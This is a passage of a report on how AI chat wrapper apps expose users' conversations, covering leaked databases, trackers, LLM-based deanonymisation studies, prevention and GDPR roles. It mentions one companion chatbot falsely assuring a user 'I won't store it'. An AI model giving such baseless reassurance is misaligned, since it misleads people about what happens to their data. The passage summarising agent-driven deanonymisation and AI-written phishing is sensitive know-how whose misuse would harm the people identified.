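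For most people, a provider's own app is probably safer than a wrapper for storing conversations. An estimated one in ten to one in five wrappers leave user data open at any one time, and nothing published suggests that the big providers' archives are open anywhere near as often.

For trackers the case is weaker. The Stony Brook team did not compare wrappers with providers, but its 25 general-purpose sites can be sorted by who runs the model. Eleven belong to companies with their own models: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Kimi, Meta AI, Mistral, Pi and Qwen. Four of these (36%) sent titles to trackers. Of the other 14, mostly wrappers and aggregators, nine did (64%). With so few sites, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time. A few of the 14 are also hard to classify. Character.AI and Perplexity have trained their own models, but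 moving both into the first group barely changes the result, to five of 13 against eight of 12.

The choice of app can matter more than whether it is a wrapper or a provider's own. Jazlan and colleagues found that Duck.ai, a wrapper, contacted no third parties. Of the other 19 sites, only Gemini and Meta AI did the same, and their owners run large advertising businesses and have less need of other companies' trackers. Some sites offered a private or temporary chat mode, and the researchers saw no conversation text or identity reach a third party in that mode. So a careful user of Duck.ai may be better off than someone who uses a provider's website with the default settings, and a user of ChatOn's website in April was worse off than either.

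No study has run the same tests on wrappers and first-party apps and compared the results. The large database scans barely cover the providers, and the Madrid tracker study leaves out nearly all wrappers. The two American studies include both kinds of service but test only websites, and many wrappers are mainly phone apps. No one has checked both storage and trackers on the same apps either, so it is unknown whether the companies that leave databases open also send chats to advertisers. If they do, a tracker test, which needs only the auditor's own account and browser, could help a regulator decide which companies' databases to inspect first.

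## Judging how much harm an exposure does

The harm a leaked chat can do depends first on what the person typed, whether it leaked through a database or a tracker. No published study has sorted a wrapper's stored chats by sensitivity. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT histories, a free research chatbot and interviews with users of companion apps.

### What people tell chat apps

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used a language model to sort 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health details. Most of these contained only mild details, such as someone's age in a question about diet, but 3.62% of all conversations got one of the two highest risk scores, for details like a stigmatised illness or the name of a local hospital.

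That percentage is per conversation, and people have many conversations. The 6,532 high-risk ones average about six per person, although heavy users probably account for a large share. People with the most to hide may have declined to donate their conversations. Software had also removed names and places before the sorting began, so the study probably understates how much identifying detail people type.

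In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free chatbot access. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that software for spotting names and numbers would miss. One person asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and another wrote that they felt lonely because their parents were divorcing. Much of the sexual material was fiction, which can still reveal what its author likes. The evidence on crime is mostly about drugs, and there seems to be no good figure for confessions to more serious crimes. WildChat may have attracted people who wanted things that other services forbid.

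The best-known figure on self-harm comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07%.

People also share other people's private information. WildChat users pasted in private emails and text messages, and one draft of a recommendation letter included a student's grade. Users of companion apps describe their relatives' and friends' troubles. A wrapper company that wants to warn everyone affected by a leak has no contact details for the people its users mention, who may never have opened the app.

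Some apps also condense what they learn about a user into a list of "memories". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without a detected request from the user. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. ChatGPT had stored health information for 35% of the participants and names for 63%. If a wrapper offers a similar feature, a thief can read a one-page profile instead of three years of chats.

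### Why software can feel safer than a friend

Users of companion apps often compare the app with the people they might otherwise confide in, who may gossip. One of the 15 users whom Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed said of her chatbot that "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". The user and the chatbot have no friends in common, and the user can confide in it at any hour without being judged.

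Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, heard much the same from 17 people with AI partners. One said she trusted her AI partner more than her best friend. Another hated that people shared screenshots of her chats, but felt safe with AI. Thirteen disclosed more as the relationship developed, including sexual experiences, traumatic memories and their finances.

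This is reasonable as a judgement about gossip, since a chatbot won't tell the user's friends about an affair. But the user is also confiding in whoever runs the servers, and the chatbot's manner is no evidence of how well they run them. One participant hesitated to send a photo of herself until her AI partner told her, "I won't store it". The model had only generated a reassuring sentence, which has no effect on what the app stores.

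Eleven of these 17 users feared that their conversations might be exposed, especially to people they knew. One pointed out that some people discover through a companion app that they are gay, and asked what would happen if their parents or wife found out from a leak.

### How a history identifies its author without a name

Many companion users protect themselves by withholding their names and photos. One of Chiu and Foote's participants felt comfortable sharing any text because she thought it couldn't really be traced back to her. That may be true of a single message, but each detail she adds makes her easier to identify.

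Suppose a woman lives in a city of 200,000 people and mentions over several months that she is a nurse, has twins and grew up in Portugal. If one resident in 50 is a nurse, 4,000 people fit. If one in 60 of those has twins, about 67 remain. If one in 100 of those grew up in Portugal, the expected number is below one, so she is probably the only person who fits. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three facts are unrelated. None of the details is a secret, and she may have mentioned each in a different chat.

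A stranger still has to work out who she is, which used to take hours of searching. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with web search to do this for $1 to $4 per person. The agents received profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News with direct identifiers removed. They named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. These users had linked their forum accounts to their real names, so they were easier to identify than someone trying to stay anonymous.

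The same team tested how much the amount of writing matters by matching people's posts across film forums on Reddit. When tuned so that nine in ten of its matches were right, the system found 3.1% of the people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

Tests on interviews come closer to chat logs. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews about using AI at work, which Anthropic had published without names. They verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists seem easier to find because their projects appear in publications. An earlier paper, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), identified six of 24 scientists. Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews around real people with public web pages, and the best models named about 48% of them. The real interviews were short and mostly about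 work, so a long history of personal chats would contain more clues, but an ordinary person may also have less about them online.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) took real chatbot logs, treated each user's older conversations as identified and the most recent ones as anonymous, and used software to match the two sets by content and style. The software linked at least one conversation to the right author for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of WildChat users. At the setting that produced these results, it also wrongly matched 10% of the people who weren't in the older data.

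This method can name someone only if the attacker has other chats by the same person with a name attached. It matters most after two leaks, one with names and one without. Giving the attacker more old data didn't reliably help, because it also added more candidates. This doesn't conflict with the film result, which came from varying how much the target had written.

All these methods make mistakes, so a blackmailer who relies on them will sometimes threaten the wrong person.

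### From exposure to injury

Most serious harm from an exposure happens only if someone finds the data, copies it, links it to a person and uses it against them. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before it.

There is good evidence that strangers find open databases. Three people independently reported the open database behind Quittr, the anti-pornography app, between July and September 2025, according to 404 Media. *Viral 'Quittr' Porn Addiction App Exposed the Masturbation Habits* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of thousands. *App for Quitting Porn Leaked Users' Masturbation Habits* describes one record that gave the user's age as 14. 404 Media reports no misuse, but someone with worse intentions could have found the same data and told nobody.

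**Copying.** The Codeway researcher copied about a million messages, and someone posted what seemed to be OmniGPT's chats on a hacking forum. For most other exposures, nobody outside the company can tell whether anyone copied the data.

**Linking.** The experiments above show that chats can be linked to the people who wrote them, but there seems to be no published case of a thief using such methods on stolen AI chats. A thief often wouldn't need them, because the user's email address is in the same database. Finding the few damaging conversations among millions of dull ones used to be the harder job, but Zaman and Hoque did it for research with a freely available model on their own computers, and a thief could do the same.

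There seems to be no documented case of someone using leaked AI chats to blackmail or out a person, but there are clear cases involving comparable records. A hacker stole therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and in October 2020 published some of them and emailed patients to demand about €200 each in bitcoin. In 2024 a Finnish district court convicted a man of more than 20,000 attempted extortions but only 20 completed ones. Counting only the money lost would miss nearly all the harm, because thousands of people who never paid had to wonder whether their families would read their notes.

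Public shaming has followed leaks too. In 2015 hackers published the customer list of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, and blackmailers then threatened to tell customers' spouses. 404 Media's *How Tea's Founder Convinced Millions of Women to Spill Their Secrets* describes Tea as a "women dating safety" app. Tea's leak is closer to the wrapper cases because the app had left files in an open Firebase store. In July 2025 users of the forum 4chan passed around women's selfies and identity documents, and someone built a website to rate the women's looks.

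The evidence on fraud is indirect. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents researched people online and wrote them phishing emails, which drew about as many clicks as ones written by human experts. A stolen chat history would give such an agent better material. The evidence on stalking seems to be little more than users' fears. One participant in Ma and colleagues' study worried about being stalked because strangers had once got hold of her contacts and harassed her.

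The lack of a known blackmail case involving AI chats is only mildly reassuring, because victims have strong reasons to keep quiet and may not know which app the information came from. But tens of millions of people's chats have been exposed, and a blackmail campaign as large as the one against Vastaamo's patients would have been hard to miss.

### A worked estimate

The Codeway figures show how much depends on the unknown steps. If 25 million people had chats in the database and OpenAI's 0.15% applied to them, about 37,500 (25,000,000 × 0.0015) had written something with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

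The table multiplies that number by the share of people a thief could identify and by the chance that a hostile stranger copied the whole database. The first two shares come from Wen and Li's tests on real and artificial interviews. The 90% is an assumption that allows for throwaway email addresses. The chances of copying are also assumptions, and no data supports them.

| Share a thief could identify | People | If copying was 1% likely | 10% likely | 50% likely |
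|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (chat text only, low) | 1,275 | 13 | 128 | 638 |
| 48% (chat text only, high) | 18,000 | 180 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| 90% (email addresses beside the chats) | 33,750 | 338 | 3,375 | 16,875 |

The results differ more than a thousandfold, so any single number from a calculation like this mostly reflects the assumptions used to produce it. The bottom row probably fits Codeway best because the breach notice listed email addresses, though people who never registered may not have had an email address on file.

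The last three columns are averages, and no real exposure would match them, because a thief who copies the database gets everyone at once. If the chance of copying is 10% and the database includes email addresses, there is a 90% chance that nobody's chats reach a thief and a 10% chance that those of 33,750 identifiable people do. The averages help compare exposures, but they don't predict what happened in any one of them. They also leave out how often a thief with names and chats goes on to use them, because nobody knows. For the one copy known to exist, the researcher's sample of 60,000 users, the same 0.15% gives about 90 people.

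OpenAI's figure may not carry over to a wrapper's users, for several reasons:

- It covers one week, while a database may hold years of chats. If different people made up the 0.15% every week, 7.8% of those who used the app all year would be included at some point (52 × 0.15%). If the same people came back every week, the share would stay at 0.15%.
- It covers active users, while a wrapper's total includes people who asked one question and left. The lower count of 18 million Codeway users would give 27,000 people instead of 37,500.
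- People choose apps for different purposes. A companion app may attract more people in distress than ChatGPT does, and a homework app fewer.
- The signs are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. They also date from October 2025.

The first of these could raise the number far more than the second lowers it, so 37,500 is more likely too low than too high as an estimate of how many people had ever written such a thing. The estimate also leaves out everyone whose worst secret is an affair, a debt or an illness.

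### Whether exposure is itself an injury

People who have read the same evidence disagree about how many of the 25 million were harmed. On one view all of them were, because they lost control over who could read their words. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) analysed 2,909 Reddit posts and found that users come to see intimate chats as something like a diary. One user compared an AI company's stored memories to being surveilled at home while talking to friends. The researchers had searched for posts about privacy, so these users were probably more worried than most, but they had a point about permanence, because a leaked account of childhood abuse can't be changed the way a leaked password can.

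Legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that the law too often overlooks injuries such as anxiety and the risk of future misuse, partly because the harm to each person can look small. A woman who learns that strangers could have read her chats can be harmed even if no one ever threatens her, because she may stop asking for help or spend months waiting for a threatening email.

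The opposing view is that harm should be counted only where somebody has shown misuse. If exposure is enough, a database that was open for an hour and that nobody visited harmed as many people as one that a thief published in full, and a person who asked for a pasta recipe counts the same as one who planned a suicide. Many users also don't feel harmed. Five of Ma and colleagues' 17 participants had little practical concern about privacy, and one called her data "one drop of water in the sea". Several of Chiu and Foote's participants worried more about the company losing their chats than about it holding too many. Telling 25 million people that they have been harmed could itself cause much of the distress.

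This second view works well when good records exist. If complete access logs show that nobody opened the database, it seems wrong to say that its users suffered more than a risk they never knew about. Without logs, it favours the company that kept the worst records, because its users can never prove that anyone read their chats. It is fair to ask for proof of misuse before saying that a particular person was blackmailed, but unreasonable to require it before calling an exposure harmful if the company threw away, or never collected, the only evidence that could settle the question.

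## Preventing exposure: what developers, backend hosts and app stores can do

Once strangers have been able to read a wrapper's chats, nobody can make those chats private again, and the company may never learn who read them. The developer can do most of the prevention, but the backend host determines how easy it is to make the common mistakes, and the app stores decide which apps reach the public.

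### What developers can do, and what it costs

A developer should begin by keeping fewer chats, because deletion limits the damage from every fault, including ones that nobody has found yet. If a wrapper has collected chats at a steady rate for three years and starts deleting them after 30 days, a thief who copies the database gets about one thirty-sixth as much. This inconveniences customers who want last year's conversation back, though the app can keep older chats on the phone or let people mark the ones they want to save. The developer also has to delete uploaded files and any copies of the chats in logs and backups.

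Every data store should also deny access by default, with the developer granting one permission at a time. In Supabase this takes three steps per table: granting access to signed-in users, turning on row-level security, and adding a policy that lets people read their own rows. Supabase advises developers to treat these steps as a unit (*Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically*, 2026). A wrapper that reaches its data only through its own server can switch off the direct route to the database altogether. A forgotten permission breaks a screen during development, which is irritating, but the developer notices it at once. An unnecessary permission can go unnoticed because the app still appears to work perfectly. The same approach suits log servers and message queues, which should refuse anyone without a password.

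Keys to the model provider belong on a server, never in the app, though paying for and maintaining a server is a real burden for a hobbyist. As far as anyone has established, none of the known wrapper incidents began with a stolen key, so this measure mostly protects the developer's own money. Keys to the backend, however, can open the whole archive. Supabase automatically revokes its secret keys when they appear in public code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but that doesn't catch a key that appears only in the finished app.

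The server or the access rule must then check who owns each record on every request. The check is usually a line or two of code. It is harder to remember to include it in each new feature and to apply it to old data. Lovable, the app-building service, failed to apply it to old data. The Stack reported in April 2026 that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' conversations with its coding AI, into which people had pasted passwords and error logs. According to the researcher who found the fault, Lovable's server refused requests for a project created that month but returned everything from an older project by the same developer.

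Encryption protects chats only from people who can't access the key. Hosts commonly encrypt their disks, which protects against stolen hardware, but the database still decrypts records for anyone its access rules let in. An app developer can instead encrypt each chat on its own server before saving it. Someone who reads the database directly then sees only encrypted text, although a fault in the server could still expose readable chats. The strongest protection is to keep the key on users' devices, as DuckDuckGo does for synced chats, so that the company can't read the chats it stores.

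That version breaks several things customers expect. The server can no longer search old chats, so the phone has to download and search them. Someone who loses both the phone and the recovery code loses the history, and customer support can't restore it. A "memories" feature has to run on the phone, or the phone has to send old chats back to the server in readable form. The backend still handles the current conversation as plain text. A small company could reasonably leave this measure until last, unless it runs a companion or therapy app.

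Testing the rules with two dummy accounts takes an afternoon the first time and much less once the developer has automated it. The test should include requests from someone who hasn't signed in. One such request would have revealed the fault in an education app described in The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The app was built with Lovable, and its login check gave strangers full access and blocked signed-in users, which exposed 18,697 user records.

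A contact for reports is easy to publish, but somebody has to read the messages and have the authority to order a fix. 404 Media reported that a researcher explained the fault in Quittr to one of Quittr's developers step by step in July 2025 and then heard nothing more. In September the founder told another researcher that he would fix it within hours, but the fix came the following year, sometime before 10 March.

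The table below shows roughly how the measures would have worked in the known cases. It leaves out OmniGPT because the cause of that apparent breach is unknown.

| Case | What would probably have prevented it | What would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Codeway | An owner-only access rule | Deleting old chats; encrypting histories with users' own keys |
| 302.ai | A private file store | Deleting logs sooner |
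| Chattee and GiMe | A password on the Kafka server | Leaving IP addresses and device identifiers out of the messages |
| Vyro AI | A password on the Elasticsearch server | Keeping prompts and login tokens out of the logs |
| Bondu | An ownership check in the web portal | Deleting old chats |
| Quittr | An owner-only access rule | Acting on the first warning |
| Lovable | An ownership check on old projects as well as new ones | Acting on the report from early March |

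Closing the data store or checking ownership would have prevented the exposure in every row of the table. Both measures are old, inexpensive and well documented, so the harder problem is getting thousands of small developers to adopt them.

### What happened when MrBruh warned developers

MrBruh's scan of Android apps became a rough test of whether warning developers works. From 28 December 2025, he emailed the developers of the open Firebase projects at the contact addresses in their Google Play listings. According to *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, he sent 9,889 emails, of which 8,270 were delivered. A month later he had received 21 replies, and 228 projects, equal to 2.8% of the number of emails delivered, no longer exposed their records. The fixes made 91.8 million records private, about 6% of the total, and left 1.34 billion exposed.

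The fixed projects held about 400,000 records each on average, more than three times the average for the rest. Larger apps may be more likely to have someone who reads such emails, though one or two very large projects could produce the same average. MrBruh did not compare these projects with a group that received no email, so some of the 228 might have closed anyway. The emails also went out over the New Year holiday, and a month is a short time to wait for a fix.

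Warnings sent after an earlier scan got a much better response. SecurityWeek reported that researchers who scanned websites for the same kind of Firebase fault in 2024 tried to contact 842 of them. About 85% of the emails got through, and a quarter of the sites fixed the problem. The size of the sites doesn't obviously explain the difference. *18th March 2024* (Willison, 2024) gives a total of more than 124 million records across 900 sites and apps, or roughly 138,000 each, compared with about 129,000 per project in MrBruh's scan. Perhaps the owners of working websites pay more attention than people who once published an app, or the earlier team waited longer before counting fixes.

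Warnings about exposed keys have also worked better: about half of the keys in Demir and colleagues' study were gone within two weeks. A leaked key can leave its owner with a large bill, while a chat database can stay open for years without costing its owner anything.

### Google's reply

MrBruh reported the open projects to Google twice. Firebase's support team replied that it couldn't use outsiders' lists to notify project owners, but that Google automatically emails owners with insecure rules and shows warnings in the Firebase console. The team's example of an insecure rule was one open to everyone.

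The second reply came from Google's programme that rewards people for finding security faults in its products. Google said it cannot know whether a customer meant to make an app's data public, and that there are "extremely valid use cases" for both kinds of open rule. It said closing the projects could break customers' apps. It also argued that every customer with such a rule had chosen it "purposefully", since access is private by default and the documentation advises against both settings. Google added that it sends weekly emails about these settings. On 23 January 2026 it closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

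When MrBruh tested the console, it warned him about a rule that let anyone read and write data, but not about one that let any signed-in user do the same. Google confirmed that it had no warning for the second rule but said it was considering one. A developer who switches from the first rule to the second therefore sees the warning disappear and could easily conclude that the data is safe, although anyone can still sign up and read it.

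Google is right that some data, such as a restaurant's menu, should be public, and that you can't tell an owner's intentions from a rule alone. But "purposefully" is too broad. It includes a developer who chooses to copy a one-line rule to stop an app from breaking, and who may not know that the rule lets strangers read everyone's chats.

The argument about broken apps is also weaker than it looks. Firebase already cuts off apps in test mode after 30 days, following an email that some developers don't understand. For other open rules, it could ask the owner to confirm once that the data is meant to be public, and close access only if nobody answers after several reminders. Confirming would take a restaurant owner about a minute. Apps whose developers have stopped reading email might stop working, which would hurt the people who use them. For an abandoned app full of private chats, that seems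 better than leaving it open.

Google's weekly emails may work better than MrBruh's results suggest, because his results did not include developers who had already fixed their rules after hearing from Google. If the emails went out as Google described, many of the people he wrote to had probably ignored several warnings already, which would help explain why so few responded to his. Even with Google's emails, more than 11,000 projects were still open.

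### What Lovable and Supabase have changed

Lovable's position has been much like Google's. In 2025 it disputed CVE-2025-48757, an official vulnerability record for apps built with its service, arguing that each customer had accepted responsibility for protecting the app's data. When the Handelsblatt study appeared in November 2026, Lovable called the problem industry-wide. Cornelißen reports that Lovable's documentation still makes users responsible for making sure an app is secure enough for its purpose.

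Lovable now scans apps before they go live. A quick scan runs automatically when a user publishes and looks for missing access rules, among other things. A more thorough "deep scan" runs only if the user starts it. Lovable acknowledges that neither guarantees security. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), by a researcher who examined apps made with the service, argues that Lovable's original scan gave "a false sense of security" because it failed to detect the misconfigurations that exposed data. A scanner that only looks for missing rules will pass an app whose rules let everyone in. Lovable also hosts the apps its users publish, so it can suspend an unsafe one instead of only warning its owner.

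Other app-building services have defended public settings as the customer's choice. When Red Access found sensitive data in apps made with several of these tools, the head of Replit told Axios that public apps being reachable on the internet "is expected behavior". But researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public by default. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, doubted that anyone could teach security to everyone who now builds apps.

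Supabase has done the most to protect apps whose developers take no security steps themselves. Supabase (2026) said in January that, besides setting safer defaults, it emails the owner when someone creates an unprotected table and sends a weekly summary of faults. For tables created outside its dashboard, a developer can install a trigger that turns on row-level security automatically. Under a newer default, apps cannot access new tables until the developer allows it. Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, confirms that this default reached existing projects on 30 October as planned.

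That default doesn't close older tables. UpGuard's count of readable databases, which Loupia reported in late September, came almost four months after Supabase began applying the default to new projects. Many of those databases probably predate the change.

The new default also has a weak point in its error messages. When an app can't reach a table, the database returns the exact command that would grant access, and Supabase expects AI coding tools to use it to correct themselves. In the company's own example, the command opens the table to visitors who haven't signed in. A tool that runs it on a table without row-level security will get the app working but expose the whole table, which is the mistake the change was meant to prevent. The default still helps because a person or tool now has to grant access explicitly, and a reviewer can find that step in the code.

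### What the app stores review

Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store and scans it for malware. According to heise, the review combines automated and human checks, usually takes one to two days and apparently doesn't cover developers' backends. Apple's *App Review* lists common problems with apps, including inaccurate screenshots, clumsy interfaces and missing explanations of why an app wants access to data.

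Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require "appropriate security measures" to keep outsiders away from users' information, and the backend must be running during the review. But the reviewer normally uses the app from a single demo account, where an app with open access rules looks the same as one with good rules. Most of the fault lies on someone else's servers, outside the file that the developer submits. The developer can also change an access rule the day after approval without sending Apple anything.

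Those difficulties don't explain why reviews miss faults inside the app itself. Fox News' *Thousands of iPhone apps expose data inside Apple App Store* reports that Cybernews found easily extracted secrets in thousands of approved iPhone apps. Apple already has the apps' files and could search them for the best-known kinds of private key.

In November 2025 Apple added a rule aimed more directly at wrappers (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*). Developers must disclose where they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. Cult of Mac notes that Apple had never singled out AI companies in its store policies before. Apple enforces the rule in at least some reviews. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer complains of repeated rejections and reproduces the notice. It requires the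 app to state what data it sends and who receives it, and to ask the user's permission.

A consent screen can tell users that a wrapper app sends their questions to OpenAI or Google, which they may not know. But it covers the model provider's copy of the conversation, and the wrapper's own archive is usually the greater risk. Codeway left its database open, which a consent screen would not have prevented.

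Google Play relies heavily on a "data safety" label that the developer fills in. *KeyDroid* (2025) explains that every app needs one, even if its developer declares that it collects nothing. Data counts as collected once the app sends it off the phone, so the label must cover chats that a wrapper keeps on its own servers but not chats that stay on the phone. Google can block updates to an app or remove it if the label doesn't match the app's behaviour.

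### Whether the labels are accurate

Developers fill in the labels themselves on both stores. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* says they are responsible for keeping their answers accurate and can change them at any time without submitting a new version of the app.

Researchers have mostly tested the labels by comparing them with the same apps' privacy policies. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) used a language model to read the policies of 6,051 Android apps, and *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for games and other popular apps. *PrivPRISM* also cites a small manual check by the Mozilla Foundation and a study by Arkalakis and colleagues of how apps behave while running. BetaNews' *Mobile apps expose sensitive data and create privacy risks* covers tests by the security company NowSecure.

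| Study | Apps | What the researchers compared | Apps with a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android apps | Label and privacy policy | Over 90% |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games | Label and privacy policy | 53% |
| The same study | 1,711 other Android apps | Label and privacy policy | 61% |
| Mozilla, as Silva and colleagues report it | 40 apps | Label and privacy policy | Nearly 40% |
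| Arkalakis and colleagues, from the same source | Nearly 5,000 Android apps | Label and observed behaviour | 81% |
| NowSecure, as BetaNews reports it | iPhone apps, within a test of 50,000 apps | Declared data and observed collection | 35% |

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is because Khatun and Bello checked 14 categories of data for both collection and sharing, which gives each app 28 chances for a mismatch. If each comparison had only a 10% chance of a mismatch, independently of the rest, about 95% of apps would have at least one (1 − 0.9²⁸). Their finding that roughly a third of the individual disclosures disagreed is more informative. Some of those mismatches will be the language model's reading errors. Others may arise because a company wrote one policy for all its products, including data that this app never handles. Silva and colleagues found that 65% of the games reused a policy.

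The studies of observed behaviour are better evidence about accuracy, but they may reveal little about chats. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the policies and labels of 2,611 Android apps in Spain with their network traffic, and the discrepancies often involved technical device data. No published study has checked whether wrappers' labels mention stored conversations.

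If a developer declares that an app collects and shares messages, users can therefore believe it, since the developer has little reason to invent this. A blank entry is much weaker evidence of what the app does. Even a completely accurate label describes what the company collects, not whether strangers can read it.

### Who can prevent the most for the least

The backend host is probably best placed to prevent exposure from open databases and file stores. One change to a default setting applies to every new project, whereas MrBruh had to write to nearly ten thousand developers to get 228 fixes. Checking projects and notifying developers also takes little time or money. Once he had the apps' Firebase settings, MrBruh checked 800,000 projects in about five hours, and his email service charged $20 for up to 20,000 messages. Google could do the same without downloading any apps, and it already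 knows who owns each project.

Better defaults at Firebase or Supabase would not have prevented every exposure. Imagime and Vyro AI left their own servers unprotected, and Bondu's fault was in its web portal. Of the six wrapper and chatbot incidents compared earlier, only Codeway and 302.ai clearly involved a misconfigured data store at a large host. But hosts' settings can still protect a large number of people, because Codeway alone exposed 18 to 25 million, against about 400,000 for Chattee and GiMe.

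Only developers can delete old chats, check ownership inside their own servers and keep message text out of logs. They also know which data they meant to publish, which Google says it does not. But the developers who most need the advice are the least likely to read it. It makes sense to have the host prevent careless mistakes and to hold developers responsible for the rest.

App stores could catch exposures that developers miss, with moderate effort. Apple already asks for a demo account, so it could ask for two from apps that store private messages and try to open one account's chat from the other. Google runs both Google Play and Firebase, so it could check an app's Firebase database before approving an update. Most of these exposures seem to be mistakes, and a check at release would catch many of them, although a dishonest developer could show the reviewer a secure backend and change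 it later. The checks would also delay some harmless apps, and small developers would object, with some justification, to another reason for rejection.

### What a user can check before confiding in an app

No ordinary user can see a wrapper's access rules, and trying to get past them may be illegal. A few checks take about ten minutes and can at least rule out some of the worst choices:

- Find out who makes the app. heise advises particular caution with unknown developers. Apple requires an easy way to contact the developer, so it is worth sending a short question about how long the company keeps chats. MrBruh's bounced emails suggest that about one listed address in six doesn't work.
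- Open the privacy policy and look for how long the company keeps chats and how to delete them. Of the 16 health chatbots that Wairimu and Iwaya examined, five failed Google Play's rules for privacy policies, mainly by leaving this out, and two of the five had no accessible policy at all.
- On an iPhone, see whether the app names the AI company it uses and asks permission before sending the first message. If it doesn't, the developer may be ignoring Apple's rule, or may not have updated the app since Apple introduced it.
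- Search for the app's name and the developer's name together with "leak" or "exposed". A result is worth taking seriously. Finding nothing means little, since most exposures never become public.
- Use the app without an account if possible, or sign up with an email address that doesn't contain a real name and isn't used elsewhere. This would have helped Codeway's users more than any setting in the app, because the breach notice listed email addresses alongside the chats.
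- Try deleting something before confiding anything. Apple requires apps that offer accounts to let people delete them inside the app, so an iPhone user can create an account, write a harmless chat and see whether deletion works. This can't prove that the company erased its logs and backups, but an app with no way to delete an account is breaking the store's rules.

None of these checks can show that the database is closed. If being linked to a question would seriously harm the user, it is safer to use an app that keeps no readable archive, or to leave out their name, employer, town and anything else that would help a stranger identify them.

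## Working out who is legally responsible

When those precautions fail, a user may want to know who owes her compensation. Suppose the woman who asked about her antidepressant lives in Germany and uses a wrapper made by a company in Turkey. The company buys its model from a US provider and rents its database from a US backend host. One of its developers wrote an access rule that lets any signed-in user read every chat, and a stranger signed up and copied some of them. These facts are close to the Codeway exposure, and no court is known to have ruled on that case.

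The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives companies different duties depending on their role. A controller "determines the purposes and means" of handling personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A company's role depends more on what it decides about the data than on the label in its contract. The same company can be the controller of one copy of a chat and the processor of another.

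### Who controls each copy

| Copy | Who decides why it exists and how long it lasts | Likely roles |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper's database and logs | The wrapper company | Wrapper: controller. Backend host: processor |
| The provider's temporary copy, used to write the reply | The wrapper company | Wrapper: controller. Provider: processor |
| The provider's log for detecting abuse | Mostly the provider | Disputed, but the provider is probably a controller |
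| An aggregator's copy | The wrapper company, unless the aggregator keeps it for its own purposes | Aggregator: processor, or controller of what it keeps for itself |
| Chat titles sent to a tracker | The wrapper and the tracker's owner | Probably joint controllers for collecting and sending them |

The backend host owns the machines and designed the database software, but the wrapper company decides whose chats are stored and who may read them. A woman who uses the app has no duties under the GDPR, even if her chats describe her sister's divorce, because the regulation doesn't apply to purely personal activities.

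Model providers describe their role in much the same way. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) did not apply to content that OpenAI handled on behalf of API customers. Similarly, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites complying with data protection laws*, guidance for people who publish websites through ChatGPT, describes OpenAI as usually the controller for its own users but as handling site visitors' data on the site owner's instructions. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its role, and a court could disagree.

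The tracker row follows the EU Court of Justice (CJEU)'s 2019 ruling in *Fashion ID*. A clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, a wrapper company is responsible when trackers on its own pages send chat titles to Google or Meta.

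The company that leaks the data isn't always the controller. For example, the sex-doll maker ran its support chatbot through 302.ai, which left the customers' chats exposed, but the maker was probably the controller of those chats. Under the GDPR, the customers could claim against the maker, and perhaps against 302.ai.

### When a provider becomes a controller

A processor that makes the controller's decisions becomes a controller itself "in respect of that processing". The most likely example is the log that providers keep to detect abuse. The provider decided to create this log and chose how long to keep it, largely for its own protection and without the wrapper company asking for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines that a controller should decide which data to keep, for how long, and who may see them.

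Providers can reasonably point out that the GDPR requires processors to secure their services too, which is hard to do without watching for attacks. The wrapper company also agreed to the log when it accepted the contract, so the provider can describe the log as part of the customer's instructions. The Board's guidelines allow a processor to write the standard contract.

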